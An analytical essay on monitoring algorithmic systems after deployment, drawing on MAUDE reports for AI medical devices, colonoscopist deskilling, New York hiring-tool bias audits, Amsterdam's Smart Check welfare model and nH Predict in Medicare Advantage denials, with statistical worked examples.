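Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to their MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports in total, barely more than one per device over 14 years. Two products accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. One is a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, with 275. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of reports, but its own breakdown by product type allows 82% at most.)

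Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers of these two products may be more diligent about reporting, so the products may not be the most dangerous. The concentration of reports in two products also undermines the disproportionality methods regulators use on drug reports, because a device's reports would be compared largely with complaints about misidentified microbes and wrong glucose readings.

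The labels on the reports are unreliable. Two of the 943 reports recorded a death, both in users of the glucose meter, but neither narrative gave a reason to blame the meter. Another report recorded an injury after heart-scan software missed a patient's disease, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. A system that forwards heart monitor alarms to staff had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

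None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. A supervisor therefore cannot use them to check whether a device fails more often in one kind of hospital, or whether its failures became more common after a software update.

Even complete forms would not reveal a slow decline in a device's performance, because MAUDE has no category for it. A manufacturer has nowhere to record a change in the device's patients or in the relation between its inputs and the disease. Nor can it record that the device gives very different answers for similar patients, or makes more mistakes in one ethnic group than in another. The rules do not count any of these as adverse events.

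Babic and colleagues give an example of why individual reports cannot fill this gap. A device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. Each patient had a 20% chance of being healthy according to the device, so none of the 70 healthy patients is a malfunction when considered alone. The fault is obvious only to someone who has all 100 results. Also, no one would file a report if doctors found a device useless and started ignoring it.

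Their main proposal is a quarterly update in which manufacturers would tell the FDA about changes to training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use the device. The updates would cost little and would help explain problems that someone had already noticed. But manufacturers can report only the changes they know about, and an update without patient outcomes could meet a reporting requirement without helping regulators detect harm. They also suggest that regulators request performance figures for different groups of patients, which would be more valuable than the updates.

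### How much reassurance an empty record gives

Most AI devices have no reports at all. Should that reassure a supervisor? Ren and colleagues make it possible to estimate an answer, because they also recorded which of their 903 devices manufacturers had recalled by August 2024:

| | Recalled | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| At least one MAUDE report | 14 | 38 |
| No MAUDE report | 29 | 822 |

Two thirds of the recalled devices had no MAUDE report, compared with 96% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of an empty record is 0.67/0.96, or about 0.7. Knowing that a device has no reports therefore lowers its estimated chance of having been recalled from 4.8%, the rate for all AI devices, to 3.4%. Adding safety notices from 18 European countries doesn't help much. Of the 826 devices that appeared in neither source, 22 had been recalled, just over half of all the recalled devices.

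Devices with at least one adverse-event report were much more likely to have been recalled than devices with none (a likelihood ratio of about 7). This ratio probably overstates how well reports warn of recalls, because Ren and colleagues did not require the report to come before the recall, and a recall may itself prompt reports.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A manufacturer may recall a device over a labelling error that hurt nobody, and recalls usually happen because someone has noticed a specific fault. Slow harms are less likely to prompt a report or a recall, so the absence of both is probably even weaker evidence against slow harms than against other harms.

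### How few devices have been tested on patient outcomes

An empty record would matter less if trials had already established that the devices help patients. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues (2026) looked for such trials in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They searched a US trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025:

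| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Linked to a trial with posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies measured diagnostic accuracy instead, according to Ashoo (2026), in *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested*.

The other 1,354 devices may still have been tested. Ren and colleagues found that 505 of their 903 devices had a publicly reported study of clinical performance, a category that includes studies of accuracy. The registry search may also have missed trials registered under a different device name or in another country. Few people would demand a mortality trial for software that measures the size of an organ.

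But accuracy studies measure only how often a device is right, and supervisors also need to know how doctors change after working with it for months. Even a trial that measures patient outcomes may miss this if the same doctors treat patients with and without AI, since any change in those doctors affects both groups.

### Loss of skill among Polish colonoscopists

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

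*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

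| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the cause was a loss of skill, about 39 of the 648 patients had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found with the skills they had a few months earlier.

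Any of these 39 cases would be very unlikely to lead to a MAUDE report. The patient hears that the examination found nothing. If cancer develops years later, nobody can tell whether the doctor missed an adenoma or it grew afterwards. The AI device was switched off, so there was no device malfunction to report.

Data collected with the AI on would not reveal the problem either. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have seen the rate go from 28.4% to 25.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that compared AI with no AI after the introduction would have seen 25.3% against 22.4% and might have concluded that AI was helping. The detection rate with AI combines two things:

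detection rate with AI = doctor's unaided rate + what the AI adds

Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients unaided and the software adds six percentage points, for a total of 34%. If the doctor's unaided rate drops to 22% while an improved version of the software adds 12 points, the total is still 34%. The hospital's monthly reports would show no change, and the decline would matter only when the software failed or the doctor moved to a clinic without it. To detect the decline, someone has to measure the doctor's performance with the software off and compare it with a baseline from before the software was introduced.

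The main objection to the Polish result is that the study was observational. It had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months, so some other change may explain the result. Workload is the most obvious candidate. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The detection rate with AI was also below the earlier unaided rate, although randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection. Heavier workloads or different patients could explain this if they lowered detection both with and without AI. Another possible explanation is that the doctors had become less skilled and the software made up for only part of the loss.

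The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69), so differences in these do not explain it. Choosing by date whether to use the AI also made it harder for doctors to save it for difficult patients. Still, three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, so I'd treat the result as a signal to investigate further. A follow-up study could introduce the software at different centres at different times and measure the unaided detection rate at all of them. If the rate fell equally at centres still waiting for the software, AI would not be the cause.

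Detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% probability takes more than 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period, so a hospital could not monitor individual doctors this way. If AI adds 2.9 points, as in Poland, switching it off for 800 patients would leave about 23 with an adenoma that it would have helped find. But most adenomas never become cancer, so switching off the AI is much easier to justify here than withholding a sepsis alert. Doctors could also review recorded videos without AI, which would put no patients at risk but might not reflect how carefully they look during a real examination.

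### The FDA's contract with ECRI

The FDA has recognised that it needs more than individual reports. In 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including which data sources to use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates medical devices, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice.

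According to Yesil, participating US hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group, and ECRI will analyse 12 months of post-deployment data. The public will get interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so if the 12 months begin only then, the full data will not be available until spring 2028.

Yesil calls this a nationwide surveillance system. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was more modest in November, saying that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating devices (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). His description seems closer to the terms, since a year of data from volunteer hospitals is a pilot. These hospitals probably monitor their AI better than most, so their results may look better than a typical hospital's.

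The project could still give the FDA what MAUDE lacks: results for all of a device's patients at a hospital, including those whose cases nobody would report. That depends on whether hospitals supply the number of uses, later diagnoses and results by patient group, or only the devices' outputs. Even with all of these, the data would have no baseline from before deployment, so they could reveal a device that got worse during the year, but not skills that doctors had lost before the data began. Hospitals about to install a device could fix this cheaply by first recording how well their staff perform without it.

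The contract covers AI-enabled medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA regulates only a subset of health AI as devices. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly quality and safety managers, the AI tools they encountered most often were scribes that write up consultations (37%). These are generally not regulated as devices.

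ECRI's own reporting network covers more of these tools. It has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 ECRI expanded it to include AI. Health workers can confidentially report any suspected AI error, even one caught before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of serious risks.

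The network therefore accepts near misses and faulty outputs that MAUDE's rules would exclude. But reporting is voluntary, the network does not measure exposure, and staff have to recognise an error before they can report it. In ECRI's survey, 31% of respondents said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were not sure whether they had seen a wrong output.

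## Outcomes by group in New York hiring and Amsterdam welfare

The FDA's device reports do not include results by patient group, but two cities have collected such figures for other uses of AI. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish how automated hiring tools treat applicants of different sexes and races, though these figures have rarely had any effect. Amsterdam measured which welfare applicants a model wrongly flagged for investigation, first on past applications and then in a live pilot. The results led the city to abandon the model within months.

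### The impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and compares it with the highest rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

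*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone does not prove whether a tool discriminates.

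Some tools give applicants a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which can make the gap look smaller than it is at the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the rates are about 6.3% and 3.8%, a ratio of 0.60.

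Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require any specific action in response to the results, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

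For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

This doesn't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also have posted the audit where it is hard to find on its website, or kept it private after seeing the results. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

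Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The city fines them at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a discrimination suit. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the students' sample were below 0.8. But people who work for auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began, though it may have stopped using the tool.

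### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and published the findings that December. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. A better helpline would help only a little, because rejected applicants cannot see a tool's selection rates.

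The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Correcting these faults in the audits would make the figures more trustworthy but would not necessarily make the tools fairer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm conducts bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department refused to research why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody complains about. Its reply is therefore weak reassurance, since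 it would probably lack evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive action from the department across its work. The department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees, but does not change the audit rules.

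Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it. New York's law sets no such standard, but it does require figures that would help someone apply the Illinois one. Connecticut will require notices to applicants from October 2027, but no bias audits.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. That is a share of audits, so it isn't directly comparable with the much lower figure of nine in 386 ratios. An audit can report ratios for seven racial groups, two sexes and 14 combinations of the two, so one low ratio among them is unsurprising. Comparing every group with the one that has the highest rate makes low ratios even more likely, because the highest measured rate is often partly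 due to chance.

Applicants may decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the ratio between two groups' selection rates. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and 20 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.75 if the tool rejected them all (45/120 women advanced) and 1.08 if it advanced them all (65/120).

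On this worst-case assumption, 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resemble the known ones in race and sex, the figure falls to 28%. The researchers admit the worst case is unlikely, but a supervisor can't tell from the audit how unlikely it is.

Some audits used no data from real applicants. New York City allows "test data" where an employer has too few records, and sets no standards for it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores average the same for every group whatever the tool does, so an audit based on them cannot detect bias in the tool.

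### How many applicants an audit needs

Suppose that a tool really does advance 50% of men and 40% of women. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided 5% test, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.4, this is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. The same impact ratio takes far more people to detect if the tool is more selective:

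| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 385 |
| 20% and 16% | 0.8 | 1,440 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | 6,740 |

In small samples, the four-fifths rule can flag fair tools as well as miss real gaps. If a fair tool advances half of all applicants and the auditor has data on 100 men and 100 women, the lower group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the higher group's about one time in nine. The city has not set a test of statistical significance, so a published ratio of 0.78 may come from 50 applicants or 50,000.

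Gaps in outcomes are hardest to detect for small groups. If the comparison group is very large, about 190 people from the smaller group are enough to detect a gap between rates of 50% and 40%. But if the smaller group makes up 2% of applicants, the employer needs nearly 10,000 applicants in total to reach that number. New York City lets auditors leave out any group below 2%. This is statistically sensible, but as a result the audits often omit Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

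A supervisor looking for slow-onset harm wants to know whether the ratio is getting worse, which is harder still to detect. Suppose men's selection rate stays at 50% while women's falls from 45% one year to 40% the next. Detecting that change takes about 3,100 men and 3,100 women in each year, eight times as many as detecting the gap between 40% and 50% in a single year.

### How pooling hides a trend

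To include more people, an audit in New York City can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. The city doesn't prescribe which period the data must cover.

Suppose ten employers of equal size share a tool that advances half of all men and half of all women. One employer changes its settings, and the tool now advances only 30% of its female applicants. That employer's ratio of women's to men's rates falls to 0.6. The pooled rate for women falls only from 50% to 48%, so all ten employers can publish a ratio of 0.96.

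Pooling years delays the bad news. In this example, men's selection rate stays at 50%, the number of applicants is constant, and each audit uses all the data so far:

| Year | Women's selection rate | Ratio for that year | Ratio in the pooled audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.70 | 0.85 |

By the fourth year the tool is well below the four-fifths line, and the audit is still above it.

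Some of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues could compare between 2023 and 2024 combined new data with old, and others seemed to reuse the previous year's period. An audit that reuses the same records cannot show anything that has happened since. Some employers also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which removed the earlier figure that a supervisor would need for comparison.

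Pooling can also create a gap that no individual employer has. Suppose one employer advances 60% of its 800 male and 200 female applicants, and another advances 20% of its 200 male and 800 female applicants. Each advances men and women at the same rate, but the pooled rates are 52% for men and 28% for women, a ratio of 0.54.

Still, pooling is the best way to find a small bias that a tool shows at every company using it. If ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and the true selection rates are 50% and 40%, each employer has only about a 30% chance of detecting the gap, while an analysis of the combined data would almost certainly detect it. A supervisor should therefore ask for the number of applicants and selections by group, separately for each employer and each quarter. It can then pool the counts itself and still have the separate figures, which can't be recovered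 from a pooled ratio.

### How Amsterdam adjusted Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published in MIT Technology Review, reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city built an AI system called Smart Check to decide which applications to investigate. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, without repeating the national childcare benefits scandal.

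The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, age and nationality. It flagged anyone whose risk score exceeded 0.56.

To test whether the model was fair, the city had to choose a definition. The choice mattered a great deal, as figures for the original model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* make clear:

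| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, since flags against them were more often wrong. The results differ because the reviewers judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When these rates differ between groups, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The rates may reflect prejudice, since the city admitted that the reviewers' judgments were partly subjective.

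Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

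The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among applicants who had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and characteristics associated with a non-Western nationality. On the past applications, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

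### What the live pilot showed

Amsterdam ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while the city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.) The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing whom to investigate.

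Flags probably increased because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, given that more than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports notes that raising the cut-off would have been easy. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

Chance could have shifted the figures. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. With a fair model, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take about 2,000 people of each sex. The figures could also have shifted because investigators became more or less strict in judging flagged cases, even if the model stayed the same.

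Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for another 12 months, which at the pilot's pace would probably have brought in enough applications to settle the question. But the city could not rule out that it was discriminating against real people in the meantime, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city could have kept testing without that risk by running the model silently, as it had on the earlier applications.

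Stopping the model did not end the bias, because applications went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes had also fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. It is unclear whether the model was worse than the caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, which would allow a comparison, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening and that no comparison was possible.

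Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap, a side effect the city did not look for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women.

The episode is strong evidence that a fairness test before launch can't replace figures from live use. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. A supervisor who relied on that entry would not learn of the pilot's results.

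### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Amsterdam at least checked its model using an outcome close to the harm it feared. A comparison between groups that uses a different outcome can show no disparity and still miss that harm.

US health systems used a commercial score to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the score at one large hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

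The score was fair when judged by cost but not when judged by illness. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, so the score understated how sick Black patients were. Choosing equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

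A count of conditions depends on doctors' diagnoses, which also require access to care, but the researchers found the same pattern in blood pressure and laboratory results. When they and the developer changed the model to predict a combination of cost and illness, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

A report comparing predicted and actual costs by race would have looked reassuring every year, and could have continued to even as the harm grew. If Black patients found it harder to see a doctor, less would be spent on their care. A retrained model would then give them lower scores, and its predictions would still match their costs.

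New York's impact ratio has a related weakness because it is based on whom a tool advances, not on who could have done the job. Supervisors therefore cannot use it to tell whether a tool is wrongly rejecting good female applicants or correctly detecting a difference in experience. A tool could also have a ratio of 1 because it advances equal shares of men and women, yet still choose the weaker women. Supervisors need independent assessments of at least a sample of rejected applicants.

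### Who may hold the group data

Every comparison in this section required data on which group each person belonged to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and several other characteristics unless an exception applies. This prohibition does not cover sex, age or nationality. Nationality is a poor substitute for ethnicity, though, since a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents counts as Dutch.

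The EU's AI Act adds an exception that lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and many welfare systems. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not work. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not give outside researchers a right to the records.

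In Amsterdam, the GDPR barred the city from sharing applicants' individual scores with Lighthouse Reports. The journalists instead wrote tests, which city staff ran on the real data before returning the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement is the first of its kind. It protected applicants' privacy, but it was slow, the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. A supervisor with the legal power to inspect the records could use the same method and check a sample of the results on site.

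US employers, unlike most lenders, may ask applicants for their race and sex for monitoring, as long as the people making the hiring decision don't see the answers. Applicants may refuse, and New York City's rules forbid auditors from guessing the missing answers, which leaves the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues found.

The larger problem in the United States is that it is unclear who will use the figures. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the Civil Rights Act, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. The Act still allows these claims against employers, so applicants can sue, but only if they can find out that they have a case.

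There are serious arguments against collecting such data at all. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, population registers that recorded religion helped the occupiers find Jews. More recently, the Dutch tax authority used nationality data when selecting families for scrutiny in the childcare benefits scandal. Wright and colleagues also cite research in which employers' diversity statements encouraged minority applicants to reveal their background, exposing them to biased decisions. The researcher Hilde Weerts points out in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that figures by group become available only after people have suffered. She argues for tackling the causes of discrimination instead of optimising models afterwards.

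These are good reasons to keep group data away from the organisation that makes the decisions, but weaker reasons not to measure at all. The original Smart Check model treated foreigners worse even though nationality was not one of its inputs, and this could be seen only with nationality data. A national statistics office could link a list of decisions to records it already holds and give the supervisor only the totals.

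Where no such records exist, a supervisor could survey a random sample of applicants. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants, fewer than 4,000 answers would be enough to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. The survey would have to reach rejected applicants too. People with the most reason to distrust the question may also be the least likely to answer.

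## Overrides and appeals in Medicare Advantage denials

Employers in New York City decide for themselves how much weight their staff give a hiring tool, and so whether the law applies to them. US health insurers similarly say that the algorithms they use to manage care only advise, and that a doctor decides. A supervisor could try to check this claim using the share of the tool's recommendations that staff override and the share of appealed denials that the insurer reverses, but both figures are easy to misread.

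Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person. The insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers, but it makes more money when members use less care. Rehabilitation after a hospital stay is an obvious place to save, since an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy, cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need the insurer's approval (prior authorisation) before they enter such a facility, and the insurer can later stop paying.

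### How nH Predict works

The best-known prediction tool for this care is nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 and that also works for other insurers. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, described the process in 2023, in stories collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page:

1. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities.
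2. The software finds similar people in a database of six million patients and estimates how long this patient will need to stay.
3. The case manager follows the patient's progress and recommends either more care or an end to payment.
4. A doctor working for naviHealth makes the final decision, which the patient can appeal.

In 2019 the tool estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not yet dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

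As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy. Comparing its predictions with actual stays would be misleading because, if payment stops on the predicted day, most patients will leave at about that time, whether or not they are ready. The stays in the database are also an imperfect measure of when patients were ready to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the score that used low spending as a sign of good health, told STAT that the length of a stay also depends on whether patients can afford it and have family to help them.

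### What is documented and what is alleged

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that case managers' target for 2022 was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the tool predicted. The target for 2023 was less than 1%. If the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, case managers had to keep their combined stays under 101 days to meet the 2023 target.

naviHealth acknowledged the 1% target but said it was one of several measures of performance, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. Former employees said that missing it could cost them their jobs, even when patients needed the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing her targets, including this one, and for late paperwork. UnitedHealth called it false that naviHealth gives staff incentives to use a tool to deny care. The target is therefore well documented,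 while its effect on decisions rests mainly on what former staff have said.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic staff, drew on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, had refused far more requests for rehabilitation care while its overall denial rate hardly moved:

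| Requests to UnitedHealthcare | Denied in 2019 | Denied in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All care in rehabilitation and similar facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All services | 7.3% | 7.6% |

nH Predict may not have caused the increase, because these figures count refusals to admit patients, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the tool did not decide admissions. The timing also suggests another cause, since UnitedHealthcare says it began using the tool in July 2019, but denials for nursing facilities rose most sharply after naviHealth took over the reviews in 2021. Stricter rules or pressure on staff could explain that rise as well as an algorithm could.

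A higher denial rate does not prove that patients were worse off. Nursing homes have their own reasons to prefer long stays, and the subcommittee's report cites research in which Medicare Advantage patients used less rehabilitation care and did as well as other patients or better. Most such studies, however, used data from 2018 or earlier.

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in November 2023, the plaintiffs go further than either investigation, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. Federal law overrode several of their claims, but the judge let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

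In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2026), a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company on 9 March to hand over documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, and on its internal AI review board. The company did not have to disclose the tool's source code or underlying data. The staff records are probably more useful than the code for studying overrides, because the code does not show what happens to a case manager who disagrees with the tool.

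The case has not reached trial, and no court has decided whether the tool replaced doctors' judgment. In August the two sides were still disputing a defence on damages, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set 14 September as the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

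### Three explanations for a low override rate

Suppose an insurer tells its supervisor that staff override only 2% of the tool's recommendations. Here are three ways that could happen with 10,000 recommendations, assuming that staff never override a correct one:

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors staff notice | Errors staff override | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is accurate | 220 | 200 | 200 | 20 |
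| Staff defer to the tool | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,800 |
| A target punishes departures | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 1,800 |

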